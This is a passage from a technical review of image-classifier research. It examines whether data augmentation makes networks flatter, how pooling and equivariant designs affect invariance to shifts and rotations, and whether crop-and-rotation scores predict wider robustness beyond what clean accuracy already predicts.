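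But networks can gain accuracy from augmentation without becoming flatter. Training on four fixed copies of each image, made with flips and crops, left the network slightly sharper than training without augmentation. On CINIC-10, the same kind of fixed copies improved accuracy as much as having 2.94 times as many images, compared with 3.79 times for new random copies. The fixed copies were therefore equivalent to about 70% as much extra data as the random ones, apparently with no help from flatness. The sharpness and accuracy measurements come from different datasets, so this comparison is only suggestive.

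The flattening may also depend on the network or the dataset. For MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100, flatness was 7.78 without augmentation, 7.79 with random flips and crops, and 3.41 with fixed copies.

With more training pictures, networks became flatter even without augmentation, and the differences between augmentations shrank. For most augmentations, flatness also rose with the number of pictures the augmentation was worth. The exception was TrivialAugment, whose networks were fairly flat at every dataset size. Geiping and colleagues suggest that some of this flatness may be artificial and unrelated to accuracy.

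### From altered pictures to flat weights

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* offers a theory of why augmentation should flatten a network. Its condition is that the altered copies of a picture $x$ can fall anywhere in a small ball around $x$, in every direction in pixel space. Suppose the network has low loss throughout this ball, and let $\gamma$ be the ball's radius. The argument then has three steps:

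1. Change the weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The network's output for $x$ changes by about $J_\theta\Delta$, where $J_\theta$ is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
2. Find a pixel change $\delta$ with the same effect, so that $J_x\delta = J_\theta\Delta$, where $J_x$ is the matching table for the pixels. The shortest such $\delta$ is at most $\sigma^\theta_{\max}/\sigma^x_{\min}$ times as long as $\Delta$. Here $\sigma^\theta_{\max}$ is the most by which $J_\theta$ stretches any weight change, and $\sigma^x_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero stretch of $J_x$.
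3. If $\delta$ lies inside the ball, the network has low loss at $x + \delta$, and therefore also at $x$ with the changed weights.

The loss therefore stays low for every weight change of length up to

$$\gamma\,\frac{\sigma^x_{\min}}{\sigma^\theta_{\max}} .$$

Inferring robustness to weight changes from robustness to pixel changes is easier than the reverse, which is difficult when each image needs its own weight change. Here, all images share the same weight change. Each image may have a different matching pixel change $\delta$, but training has covered them all. If this argument holds, flatness is a by-product of robustness to pixel changes.

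The guaranteed flat region is tiny, though. On CIFAR-100, the measured $\sigma^\theta_{\max}$ was 52.56 and $\sigma^x_{\min}$ was 0.20, a ratio of about 263. To guarantee low loss within SAM's usual radius of 0.05, the ball of altered pictures would need a radius of about 13. By the earlier rough estimate, moving a CIFAR-sized photograph by one pixel changes it by only 2.8. The derivatives are also accurate only for small changes, so they wouldn't be reliable over a distance of 13.

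Crops and rotations don't meet the condition anyway, because the pictures they produce can't fill a ball in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 pictures. The 81 crops of a picture are separate points, and rotating and translating it by any amount gives a continuous set with only three dimensions.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem compares only worst cases. With suitable augmentation, every network that fits the training pictures perfectly has at least a small flat region, while without augmentation some network could fit them perfectly and have none. The theorem doesn't show whether the network that training actually finds is flatter with augmentation or without it.

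The final bound on the loss under distribution shift closely resembles the one for SWAD and has the same distance term. That term compares the test images with the original training images, not the altered ones. Training on rotated images therefore doesn't reduce it, even though the most direct benefit such training could have is to make the training data more like rotated test images.

### Nearby copies, flatness and corruption

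The experiments tested five augmentations. AugMix blends altered copies of a picture, PixMix mixes in other pictures, RandAugment is described above, and DeepAug and StyleAug use trained networks to change how a picture looks. The table shows three measures of flatness for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Each is lower for flatter networks. "Noise limit" is the inverse of the largest amount of random noise that can be added to the weights before the loss changes by 0.05, "noisy loss" is the average loss under a fixed amount of noise, and "sharpness" uses the definition from Keskar and colleagues.

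| Training | Noise limit | Noisy loss | Sharpness | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 166.7 | 1.01 | 10.3 | 90.3% | 69.5% |
| AugMix | 116.7 | 0.52 | 7.4 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| RandAugment | 113.7 | 0.46 | 7.3 | 95.8% | 80.4% |
| PixMix | 105.3 | 0.37 | 9.2 | 95.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepAug | 66.9 | 0.71 | 11.1 | 80.9% | 68.1% |
| StyleAug | 122.8 | 1.14 | 19.8 | 90.6% | 69.5% |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix produced networks that were flatter than the ordinary network by all three measures and more accurate on corrupted images. Higher accuracy on clean images doesn't explain the whole gain, because corruption lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 20.8 points and the PixMix network's by only 6.3. But RandAugment's network, though flatter than AugMix's by every measure, was 4.4 points less accurate on corrupted images.

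*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* attributes these gains to altered copies that stay close to the original image. To check this, it measures the share of copies that lie within a distance of 0.5 of the original on CIFAR-100. The share was 9.9% for AugMix, 3.8% for RandAugment, 0.12% for PixMix, 0.01% for DeepAug and zero for StyleAug.

PixMix's result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. PixMix put far fewer copies near the original than AugMix did, yet the network trained with it was more accurate on corrupted pictures. Nearly all of its nearby copies were within 0.01 of the original, so they may be pictures that PixMix left almost unchanged. The count of nearby copies also ignores direction, so it can't show whether they fill a ball around the original.

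Results on other kinds of data don't follow the predicted pattern either. StyleAug produced almost no nearby copies but scored 83.7% on PACS, the best of the five and 3.9 points above ordinary training. The kinds of picture in PACS differ in style, so altering the style in training may have made the held-out style more familiar. PixMix scored 0.3 points below ordinary training on PACS and 4.5 points below on OfficeHome. None of the experiments tested moved or rotated pictures separately.

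### Why other augmented networks looked sharper

In the comparison of training methods from the previous section, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that rotations and crops made networks much sharper. They probably disagree with Geiping and colleagues because the two groups measured sharpness differently. Mason-Williams et al. used the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness, which describe the loss very close to the trained weights, where a confident network looks flat, whereas Geiping and colleagues moved the weights until the loss had risen a lot.

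Two hypothetical networks show how these approaches can give different results. Each network chooses between two classes, and its score gap is the right class's score minus the wrong class's. Changing the weights reduces the gap at a constant rate.

| | Ordinary network | Augmented network |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap after training | 10 | 4 |
| Fall in the gap per unit of distance | 5 | 1 |
| Curvature at the trained weights | 0.0011 | 0.018 |
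| Distance until the loss reaches 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

The ordinary network is about 16 times flatter than the augmented one when measured by curvature, but about half as flat when measured by distance. Both results are correct and come from the same two loss curves. Rankings of real networks can also depend on the measure. DeepAug's CIFAR-10 network was the flattest of the six by its noise limit but sharper than the ordinary network by Keskar and colleagues' measure.

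Geiping and colleagues computed the loss on unaltered images, and this choice, discussed in the previous section, may also play a small part. Altered images are harder to fit, so the loss on them tends to be higher and its slope larger.

Training length could also contribute. Geiping and colleagues found that gradients were noisier without augmentation early in training, and became noisier with augmentation only once the unaugmented networks began to overfit. An augmented network that stops training early also has less time to become confident. Longer training might therefore have narrowed the sharpness gap on TinyImageNet, where the augmented ResNet18 in the 2025 study was far from fitting all its training pictures. On CIFAR-10, however, the augmented network had fitted nearly all its training pictures and was still far sharper, so incomplete training can't be the whole explanation.

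The difference in weight decay explains little of the conflict. Geiping and colleagues used weight decay throughout and the 2025 baseline did not, but adding it to that baseline increased sharpness far less than augmentation did. A direct check would train the networks to equal training loss, then apply both kinds of measure to each network on the same unaltered images.

### Building invariance into the network

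A network's design can also make it less sensitive to position. Older networks such as VGG-16 follow their convolutional layers with fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every position, so moving an object changes which weights process it. Global average pooling instead replaces each feature map with its average over all positions, which preserves information about whether a feature is present but discards its location.

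Alabau-Bosque and colleagues added such pooling to a VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet. They kept its convolutional layers fixed, trained new final layers on 160 ImageNet classes, and shifted the test pictures by up to 50 pixels in each direction. The table gives the average accuracy over all these shifts and the average drop from the accuracy on centred pictures, so adding the two gives approximately the accuracy on centred pictures.

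| Network | Moved pictures | Average loss | Centred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 64% | 9 points | 73% |
| Pooling at several depths | 64% | 5 points | 69% |
| Pooling at the end only | 66% | 6 points | 72% |
| Pooling that keeps some position information | 67% | 9 points | 76% |

Pooling at several depths nearly halved the accuracy lost to translation, but the network was no more accurate on moved pictures than the original. The drop was smaller because the network was less accurate on centred pictures. Pooling only at the end is the more convincing improvement, since it raised accuracy by about two points on moved pictures and lowered it by about one on centred ones. It also cut the number of trainable weights from 5.2 million to 82,000.

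Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that architectural constraints are better than augmentation alone. Their classification results don't support this, because those results include no network trained with augmentation.

Pooling also leaves some sensitivity to small translations. VGG-16 shrinks its feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window, and the result depends on where the windows fall. For example, keeping the larger value in each pair of the row 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 1, 1, 0, which averages 0.67. Moving the pattern one place to the right gives 0, 1, 0, which averages 0.33, and moving it two places returns the average to 0.67. In tests on handwritten digits, accuracy rose and fell in the same way, peaking when the translation was a multiple of the window size.

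Anti-aliased pooling reduces this problem by blurring before it discards positions. It finds the larger value at every position, blurs the result with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and then keeps every second value. This makes the average in the example 0.5 both before and after the one-place move. Later layers can restore some sensitivity. No pooling method can prevent changes caused by new scenery at the picture's edge, as Shifman and Weiss's tests of AFC showed.

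None of this deals with rotation. Averaging removes information about a feature's position, but a vertical edge rotated to a diagonal activates different filters. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues didn't expect pooling to help with rotation or scaling. In their control test, every network lost accuracy steadily as the rotation angle increased from 0 to 20 degrees.

Designers can also build a network to treat all rotations of an image alike, but this can remove information the task needs. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation* (Berndt and Stühmer, 2026) compares such a network with an ordinary convolutional network on three-dimensional medical images. The network that treats rotations alike was more accurate on images of synapses (73.8% versus 71.6%) but much less accurate on images of organs (60.7% versus 92.0%). It may struggle to tell left from right, which matters for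 organs.

Berndt and Stühmer therefore encourage consistency under rotation without enforcing it. They split each layer's weights into a part that keeps the layer consistent under rotation and a remainder, and penalise the remainder more heavily. With equal penalties, this would be ordinary weight decay. Their method reached 77.4% on synapses and 93.3% on organs, but these scores are on ordinary test images, so they don't measure robustness to new angles.

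Augmentation can help a classifier more than built-in invariance does. Geiping and colleagues compared random horizontal flips with three designs that always give a picture and its mirror image the same answer. Training on flipped pictures gave higher accuracy with small and medium datasets, and the invariant designs caught up as the number of pictures grew. The flips must therefore have helped in some way besides teaching invariance, perhaps by adding noise to training, and flatness could be part of the explanation.

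### Comparing augmentation with flatness methods

Few experiments include both augmentation and a method that aims at flatness. The nearest comparison for rotation is Schapiro and Zhao's experiment on digits turned by 60 degrees. Adding intermediate angles to the training raised accuracy by nearly 70 points, while switching from Adam to SAM raised it by less than one. The intermediate angles were used for gradual self-training, which isn't standard augmentation, but the training images mattered far more than the optimiser in this experiment.

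The gap between SAM and augmentation is smaller for corrupted pictures. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' tests of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the baseline gained 7.7 points from SAM, 10.2 from augmentation and 12.8 from both. SAM therefore added 2.6 points on top of augmentation, though much of each gain came from higher clean accuracy. Figures from other studies can't be compared this way. For example, no test of SAM is comparable to the one that measured the effect of pooling on a 50-pixel translation.

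### Augmentation as a common cause

Augmentation could increase flatness and robustness separately. Training on rotated images helps the network label images correctly at new angles. Randomly altering the images each time they are used also adds noise, which may push the weights towards flatter regions. Among networks trained with and without augmentation, the flatter ones would then do better on rotated images, even if flattening a network had no effect on its robustness.

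The correlation between flatness and robustness can even reverse depending on how flatness is measured. Networks trained with augmentation tend to be flatter by Geiping and colleagues' distance measure but can be sharper by the Fisher-Rao norm. Robustness would then appear to go with flatness under the first measure and with sharpness under the second, although the networks' accuracy on rotated images would be the same. A correlation across networks trained with different augmentation is therefore very weak evidence about how flatness affects robustness.

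Comparing only networks trained with the same augmentation removes this problem, but then something else has to make their flatness vary. One way to vary it is to put several copies of each picture in a batch. With random flips and crops, flatness was 16.3 for ordinary batches and 11.9 for batches with grouped copies. Both networks train on the same kinds of altered pictures, so rotation is equally unfamiliar to them. If the flatter one did better on rotated test pictures, and the two were equally accurate on upright ones, familiarity couldn't explain the difference. Some other effect of the grouped batches' noisier gradients still could.

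## Whether success on small crops and rotations predicts wider robustness

Networks that give a picture the same label after small changes to it also tend to be more accurate on many other kinds of new pictures. Researchers therefore use altered pictures as a stand-in for test data they don't have. But accuracy on unaltered pictures predicts much of this wider accuracy too, and most of the evidence doesn't show that adding tests on altered pictures improves the prediction.

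### A competition to predict generalisation

In a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, entrants wrote programs to predict how well trained networks would do on new pictures. Each program received a network and its training pictures and returned one number (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). That number was supposed to be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy).

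The competition used 550 networks in eight tasks, according to *Gi and Pal Scores* (2021). The networks within a task differed in settings such as depth, batch size and weight decay. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out that they all fitted their training pictures almost perfectly, so ranking them by the gap between training and test accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by test accuracy alone. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the competition did not cover distribution shift.

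The organisers scored each program by taking the networks in pairs and asking how much its ranking of a pair revealed about which network really had the larger gap. They did this among networks that shared certain settings. Suppose deeper networks have larger gaps. A program that merely counts layers would then rank many pairs correctly, but it would score zero among networks of equal depth. If a program ranks a share $q$ of pairs correctly in every group, its score is

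$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

which is 0 for guessing, 28% when $q$ is 0.8 and 100% when $q$ is 1. A program that ranks every pair backwards also gets 100%, because its answers are just as informative once someone reverses them.

Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, describe the entry that came second. It gives each network a penalty as follows:

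1. Take a training picture, note the network's label for it, and alter the picture.
2. If the label stays the same, add the change in the probability of that label.
3. If the label changes, add a fixed penalty that depends on the alteration.
4. Repeat for other alterations and a sample of the training pictures. A larger total predicts a larger gap.

In the best version, the fixed penalty was 12 for mirroring a picture and strengthening its colours, 6 for mirroring alone, and 3 for reducing it to an edge map. It was 2 each for enlarging a central crop to full size and erasing a patch, and 1 each for strengthening colours and increasing brightness. None of these changes was a translation or a small rotation. Aithal and colleagues report only combined results in detail, so we can't tell how much the crop contributed.

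This version scored 41.8 on the competition's public tasks but only 10.6 on the private ones that decided the result. If these scores are percentages and the program did equally well in every group, it ranked about 86% of pairs correctly on the public tasks and 69% on the private ones. Aithal and colleagues chose the penalties by experiment, so the penalties may fit the public tasks too closely. The private tasks also used different datasets.

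The winning entry also used altered pictures, combining a network's accuracy on blends of two training pictures with a measure of how tightly the classes cluster in the network's features. So accuracy on altered training pictures gives some information about accuracy on new ones. This is useful when no labelled test pictures are available; otherwise, measuring test accuracy is easier and more reliable.

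Some evidence also suggests that invariance directly improves ordinary accuracy. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (2021) compares networks trained to be invariant to different alterations. On CIFAR-10, the crop-invariant network had the smallest generalisation gap and the highest accuracy. But this network was trained on crops, so the result is little help in interpreting the crop test for networks that weren't.

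### Effective invariance

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, looked at distribution shift as well as ordinary test pictures. They measured a network's stability with a number they call effective invariance. Let $p$ be the probability of the network's chosen label for the original picture, and $p_t$ the probability of its chosen label for the altered one. Then

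$$\mathrm{EI} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{p\,p_t} & \text{if the two labels are the same,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a network labels both a picture and its transformed copy "dog", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its effective invariance is 0.6, whether or not "dog" is correct. For rotation, Deng and colleagues turned each picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which avoids the blur that other angles cause, and averaged the results.

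They tested 150 networks trained on ImageNet, including older convolutional networks, transformers and networks trained on much more data. The eight test sets were the ordinary ImageNet test photographs, a blurred copy of them, three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On the main test sets, the correlation between effective invariance and accuracy was above 0.915. It was also above 0.88 on ImageNet-A and the blurred photographs, where 83 of the networks were less than 20% accurate, though the rank correlation there was as low as 0.70. For 90 CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was above 0.90 on all three test sets.

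Other measures of stability did worse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares all the predicted probabilities before and after the rotation. A lower divergence means more invariance, so a good measure would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The correlation was −0.86 on one test set but only −0.30 to 0.13 on three others. When a network is unsure, it spreads its probabilities over many labels both before and after the rotation, so the divergence is small even if the top label changes.

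The loss in accuracy after rotation was also a poor guide on changed test sets, where many networks have little accuracy to lose.

Deng and colleagues computed effective invariance separately on each test set, so predicting accuracy on ImageNet-R requires rotating the pictures in ImageNet-R. Those pictures must still be collected, although they don't need labels. The correlations therefore don't show that a rotation test on ordinary photographs predicts accuracy on drawings. Quarter turns are also far larger than the rotations in a typical crop-and-rotation test.

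Effective invariance partly measures confidence. If a two-class network's output for its chosen label is 2 higher than for the other label, both before and after a rotation, multiplying its outputs by five raises its effective invariance from 0.88 to almost 1 without changing any label. Confidence can't explain the whole correlation, since average confidence alone predicted accuracy less well than effective invariance did. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to be invariant to rotation may not follow the trend.

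### What clean accuracy already predicts

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that networks with higher clean accuracy are usually more accurate on changed data too, and that the relationship is often nearly linear. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and an artificial task about object position. It also held across network designs, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

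A strong correlation between stability and accuracy on changed pictures could therefore arise simply because both correlate with clean accuracy. If each has a correlation of 0.95 with clean accuracy, we would expect them to have a correlation of $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ with each other even if they had nothing else in common. If the measured correlation were 0.92, the partial correlation, which removes the effect of clean accuracy, would be only about 0.18. Deng and colleagues don't report a partial correlation.

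The remaining link can even run the other way. Take four invented networks:

| Clean accuracy | Rotated pictures | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% | 29% |
| 75% | 64% | 36% |
| 80% | 69% | 41% |
| 85% | 76% | 44% |

The networks rank in the same order on rotated pictures as on sketches, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.94. But both accuracies rise with clean accuracy. The trend is 10 points below clean accuracy for rotated pictures and 40 points below it for sketches. The first and last networks are one point above the trend on rotated pictures and one point below it on sketches, while the middle two are the reverse. Among networks with equal clean accuracy, the one that does best on rotated pictures would therefore probably do worst on sketches.

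Clean accuracy isn't always a good predictor. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can make the correlation negative. Another predictor would be most valuable in cases like these, but a high correlation on ImageNet-V2 doesn't show that it would work in them.

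### From artificial changes to natural ones

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed the effect of clean accuracy before comparing different kinds of robustness. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. First they fitted a trend to 78 standard networks, which gives the accuracy $\beta(a)$ on changed pictures that one would expect from a network with clean accuracy $a$. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this trend:

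$$\text{effective robustness} = a_{\text{changed}} - \beta(a_{\text{clean}}).$$

If networks with 80% clean accuracy usually score 68% on a changed test set, one that scores 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Among the standard networks, clean accuracy explained almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Deng and colleagues give a lower limit of 0.915 for the correlation, which corresponds to 84% of the variation, although their networks were more varied.

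Effective robustness alone can be misleading, because a method can raise it by lowering clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which is how much adding a method to a given network raises or lowers its accuracy on the changed pictures. A useful method should improve both measures.

They then tested whether networks that withstand artificial changes also have effective robustness to natural ones. The artificial changes were corruptions, such as noise and blur, and pixel attacks. The table gives the correlations for four natural test sets. The last two contain single frames from videos.

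| Natural test set | Corruptions | Pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to corruptions carries over moderately well to video frames, perhaps because frames often contain blur and compression. It hardly carries over to ImageNet-V2 and does not carry over to ObjectNet.

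Taori and colleagues didn't use translation or rotation as an artificial test, so their correlations don't apply directly to the crop-and-rotation test. But their networks included six trained for robustness to rotation and 27 with anti-aliased pooling, which reduces sensitivity to translation. Only training on larger and more varied datasets improved robustness to several natural shifts, which suggests that robustness to rotation or translation doesn't bring broad benefits.

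The videos also provided a worst-case test based on natural changes. A network got credit for a frame only if it correctly classified that frame and all the similar neighbouring frames, up to 20 of them, in which objects move slightly. Networks trained to withstand pixel attacks scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50, so their greater stability was no practical advantage.

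Training on artificial changes can still help with a particular natural shift. Using the DeepAugment and AugMix augmentations together beat the trend on ImageNet-R by 11.2 points. All these networks date from 2020 or earlier. Taori and colleagues say averages over many corruptions may hide a single change that predicts well, but when they looked at the changes one by one, none was a consistent predictor across the natural test sets.

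### Ranking newer networks on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting accuracy on changed, unlabelled data across 1,444 networks and 29 datasets. Neighbourhood invariance, the method closest to a crop-and-rotation test, measures how consistently a network labels altered copies of each test picture. Like effective invariance, it needs pictures from the new dataset.

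Its rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.7 on 15 of the 27 image datasets and negative on four. The table compares it with a method called agreement, described below.

| Test data | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.845 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.859 | 0.926 |
| ObjectNet | 0.875 | 0.973 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.818 | 0.197 |
| PACS | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| DomainNet | 0.235 | 0.433 |
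| TerraIncognita | 0.355 | 0.422 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.513 | −0.637 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.786 | −0.530 |

Stability under small alterations predicts accuracy fairly well on the well-known variants of ImageNet but poorly on some medical images. On CheXpert, where the test images come from a group on which networks tend to do badly, the more stable networks were usually less accurate. A network that relies on a misleading cue can be very stable, because small alterations leave the cue in place.

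None of the ten methods is plain clean accuracy, so the benchmark doesn't directly show whether altered copies add anything to clean accuracy. The agreement column gives a hint, because the simplest form of that method ranks networks by clean accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how the rate at which pairs of networks give the same label often follows a straight-line trend between clean and changed data, as accuracy does. One can therefore estimate the trend without labels for the changed data and use it to convert clean accuracy into a prediction of accuracy on that data.

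Agreement beat neighbourhood invariance on 21 of the 27 image datasets. The clearest exception is ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had mislabelled. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 do little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises rapidly with clean accuracy, so a single straight line fits the relationship badly. In this case, a network's predictions on altered copies of the images may well provide extra information.

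Yu and colleagues also repeated the test on PACS with networks trained by SWAD. The rank correlation for neighbourhood invariance was 0.778 among these networks, compared with 0.825 among ordinary ones. Neighbourhood invariance therefore helps to rank networks that were all trained by a flatness method, but this doesn't show that such methods make networks more stable.

### Signs of failure in the original data

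A crop-and-rotation test on ordinary photographs needs nothing from the new dataset, unlike effective invariance and most of the methods in *ODP-Bench*. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, ICLR 2026 poster) also uses only the original kind of data, but without altering the pictures. It measures how a network's internal features for each class are arranged, including their effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features of one class vary.

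Researchers trained several network designs on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decay and seeds. They then froze each network's features and trained a simple classifier on them to recognise CIFAR-100 classes. For five designs, accuracy on CIFAR-100 had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with effective dimension, but only 0.12 to 0.76 with accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks that squeezed each class into too few dimensions did worse on the new classes.

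Chou and colleagues next took 20 network designs from PyTorch's library, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights, and used their measures to predict which set would do better on nine new datasets. They report that these predictions were right 73.02% of the time, whereas choosing the set with higher clean accuracy was right 37.22% of the time.

This comparison makes the measures look better than they are. The newer weights always had higher clean accuracy, so choosing by clean accuracy was right 37.22% of the time, and always choosing the older weights would have been right 62.78% of the time. The measures were right 73.02% of the time, about 10 points more. The two published figures also can't cover the same cases. Twenty designs and nine datasets make 180 comparisons, and 67 out of 180 is 37.22%, but no whole number out of 180 gives 73.02%. The measures may have given a prediction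 for only some of the designs.

Success here also differs from robustness to altered pictures, because each network gets a new classifier trained on labelled pictures of new classes. The study is still a good example to follow when testing crops and rotations, because it varies the training settings within one design and compares its predictor with clean accuracy.

### What a good score supports

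A good crop-and-rotation score is evidence of good average accuracy within the tested range. If a network labels 90% of pictures correctly under random rotations of up to 15 degrees, we can expect about 90% accuracy on new pictures of the same kind, allowing for sampling error. This assumes that the angles are drawn from the same distribution and that the corners left empty by rotation are filled the same way.

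Other conclusions need further evidence:

- Worst-case accuracy can be far lower than the average. With 775 alterations per picture, as in Engstrom and colleagues' grid, even an average of 99.9% guarantees a worst-case accuracy of only 22.5%.
- Accuracy at larger angles can collapse, as Schapiro and Zhao's results at 60 degrees suggest, so those angles need their own test.
- Accuracy under other distribution shifts may follow clean accuracy and have little to do with the crop-and-rotation score. To use the score as a predictor, one should show that it separates networks with equal clean accuracy, on the kind of shift that matters.
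- Flatness need not be the cause, since random crops in training, a change in pooling or higher clean accuracy can also raise the score.
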